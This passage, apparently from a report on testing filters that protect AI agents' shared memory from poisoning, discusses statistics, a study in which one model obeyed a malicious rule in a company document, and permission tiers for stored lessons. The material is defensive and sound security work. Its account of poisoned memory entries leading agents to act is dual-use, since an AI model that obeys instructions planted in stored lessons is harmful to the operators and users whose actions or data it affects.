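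With 108 comparisons at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about five false findings if no defense had any effect. The *Holm-Bonferroni correction* reduces this risk by sorting the comparisons by p-value and testing the smallest against 0.05/108, the next against 0.05/107, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Leong reports using this correction but also describes a difference as significant when its 95% interval excludes zero. The interval criterion doesn't correct for the number of comparisons, so a later study should state which of the two determines significance.

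The study's main finding shows why average attack success is not enough to judge a defense. The best defense removed the tool that agents use to read stored values, which lowered average attack success from 88.6% to 11.1%. The rate was 0% for eight models, but for QwQ-32B it rose from 0% to 100%. With the tool, that model had recalled the rule from memory and refused to act on it, but without the tool it found the same rule in a company document and obeyed it.

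Legitimate tasks succeeded every time under this defense. But the agents could no longer read what they had stored, so the tasks apparently didn't require stored information. A reject-all filter would get a similar result in a test without updates.

Leong's intervals are probably too narrow. All the attacks used one malicious document, and the models ran at a setting meant to make their output repeatable, so the 40 runs may be little more than repeats of one result. The study's planning and reporting are better models than its range of attacks. The study also documents errors in its own test environment. In one case, a tool returned the message "Task complete" after drafting an email, and a model stopped before sending it, which would have counted as resistance to the attack.

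### Conditions for accepting a filter

Official guidance does not set a passing score for filters. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes memory and context poisoning in its 2026 list for AI agents. Karamchandani and colleagues note that this risk is especially relevant where agents read what other agents have written to a shared store. According to *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), OWASP defines memory poisoning as lasting corruption that influences future decisions, so a test that checks only what the filter admits covers only part of the risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework asks organizations to document their test sets and metrics, evaluate security, and involve assessors who did not build the system, but it does not prescribe how much risk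 is tolerable.

An operator therefore has to set its own conditions. The following five are a proposal based on the evidence so far.

The operator should set a limit for each of the five measures before the test, so that it cannot choose afterwards whichever measure the filter did well on. The upper end of each confidence interval has to meet the limit, so that a filter cannot pass a small test by luck. The limit for admitted attacks should follow from the number of attempts an attacker could make before somebody notices, as in the calculation above.

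The decision to trust a filter should rest on its worst result across all the attacks tested and all the models and memory systems the operator will use. An average could hide the one kind of lesson that gets through, or a model like QwQ-32B that the defense exposes to attack. The highest of many noisy results exaggerates the risk somewhat, but testers can correct for this by rerunning the most successful attack on new cases.

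The test should include a realistic variety of honest lessons from different agents and jobs, such as terse logs, commands, rare errors, discoveries by a single contributor, and corrections that contradict older lessons. The operator should report the false rejection rate for each group, because a filter with an overall rate of 2% could still reject every lesson of one rare and valuable kind.

Any change to the filter, its prompt, the model behind it, the agents' model or the memory system should trigger a new test. When only the model changed, Sunil and colleagues' sanitizer went from admitting nothing to admitting mostly poisoned entries. Retesting on a schedule also helps, because attackers get better models too. *SuperLocalMemory* describes contributors who behave well for a long time and then submit malicious entries, which a short test would miss.

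Finally, a lesson's permissions should match the risk that remains after testing:

| What a lesson may influence | Evidence to require |
|---|---|
| Suggestions that a person reviews before anything happens | Acceptable false rejection rate and no success by known attacks |
| Actions that an agent can undo, in an isolated environment | All limits met against an adaptive attacker, and a tested way to remove a lesson and everything derived from it |
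| Payments, deletions, sharing of private data, or skipping a safety check | A separate check of each action that doesn't rely on the lesson, whatever the filter's results |

The last row is strict for statistical reasons. Few operators could run thousands of independent adaptive attacks, and even a perfect score would not cover an attack that nobody tried. Such a check slows agents down and may block legitimate work, so the operator should also measure its false rejections.

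### The objection that testing cannot establish security

A critic could reply that none of this makes a filter secure. A test samples very few of the practically unlimited possible lessons, and the next attacker may be more inventive than the testers. Passing could even do harm if it makes an operator less careful. Designers of earlier defenses also ran adaptive tests in good faith and missed attacks that others found later.

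Testing a filter on a larger sample of attacks cannot show that it will stop attacks nobody has thought of. A mathematical proof can, but only if its assumptions hold, such as that a secret key stays secret. Proofs also work better for rules about which actions an agent may take than for judgments about whether a lesson is true.

Testing is still useful. One successful attack proves that a filter can fail, and an operator who learns this before deployment can choose another filter or give lessons fewer permissions. A failed search for attacks proves much less, but it can justify letting lessons influence actions whose failure the operator could tolerate. That result cannot justify removing the other safeguards, and it becomes weaker evidence as attackers improve.
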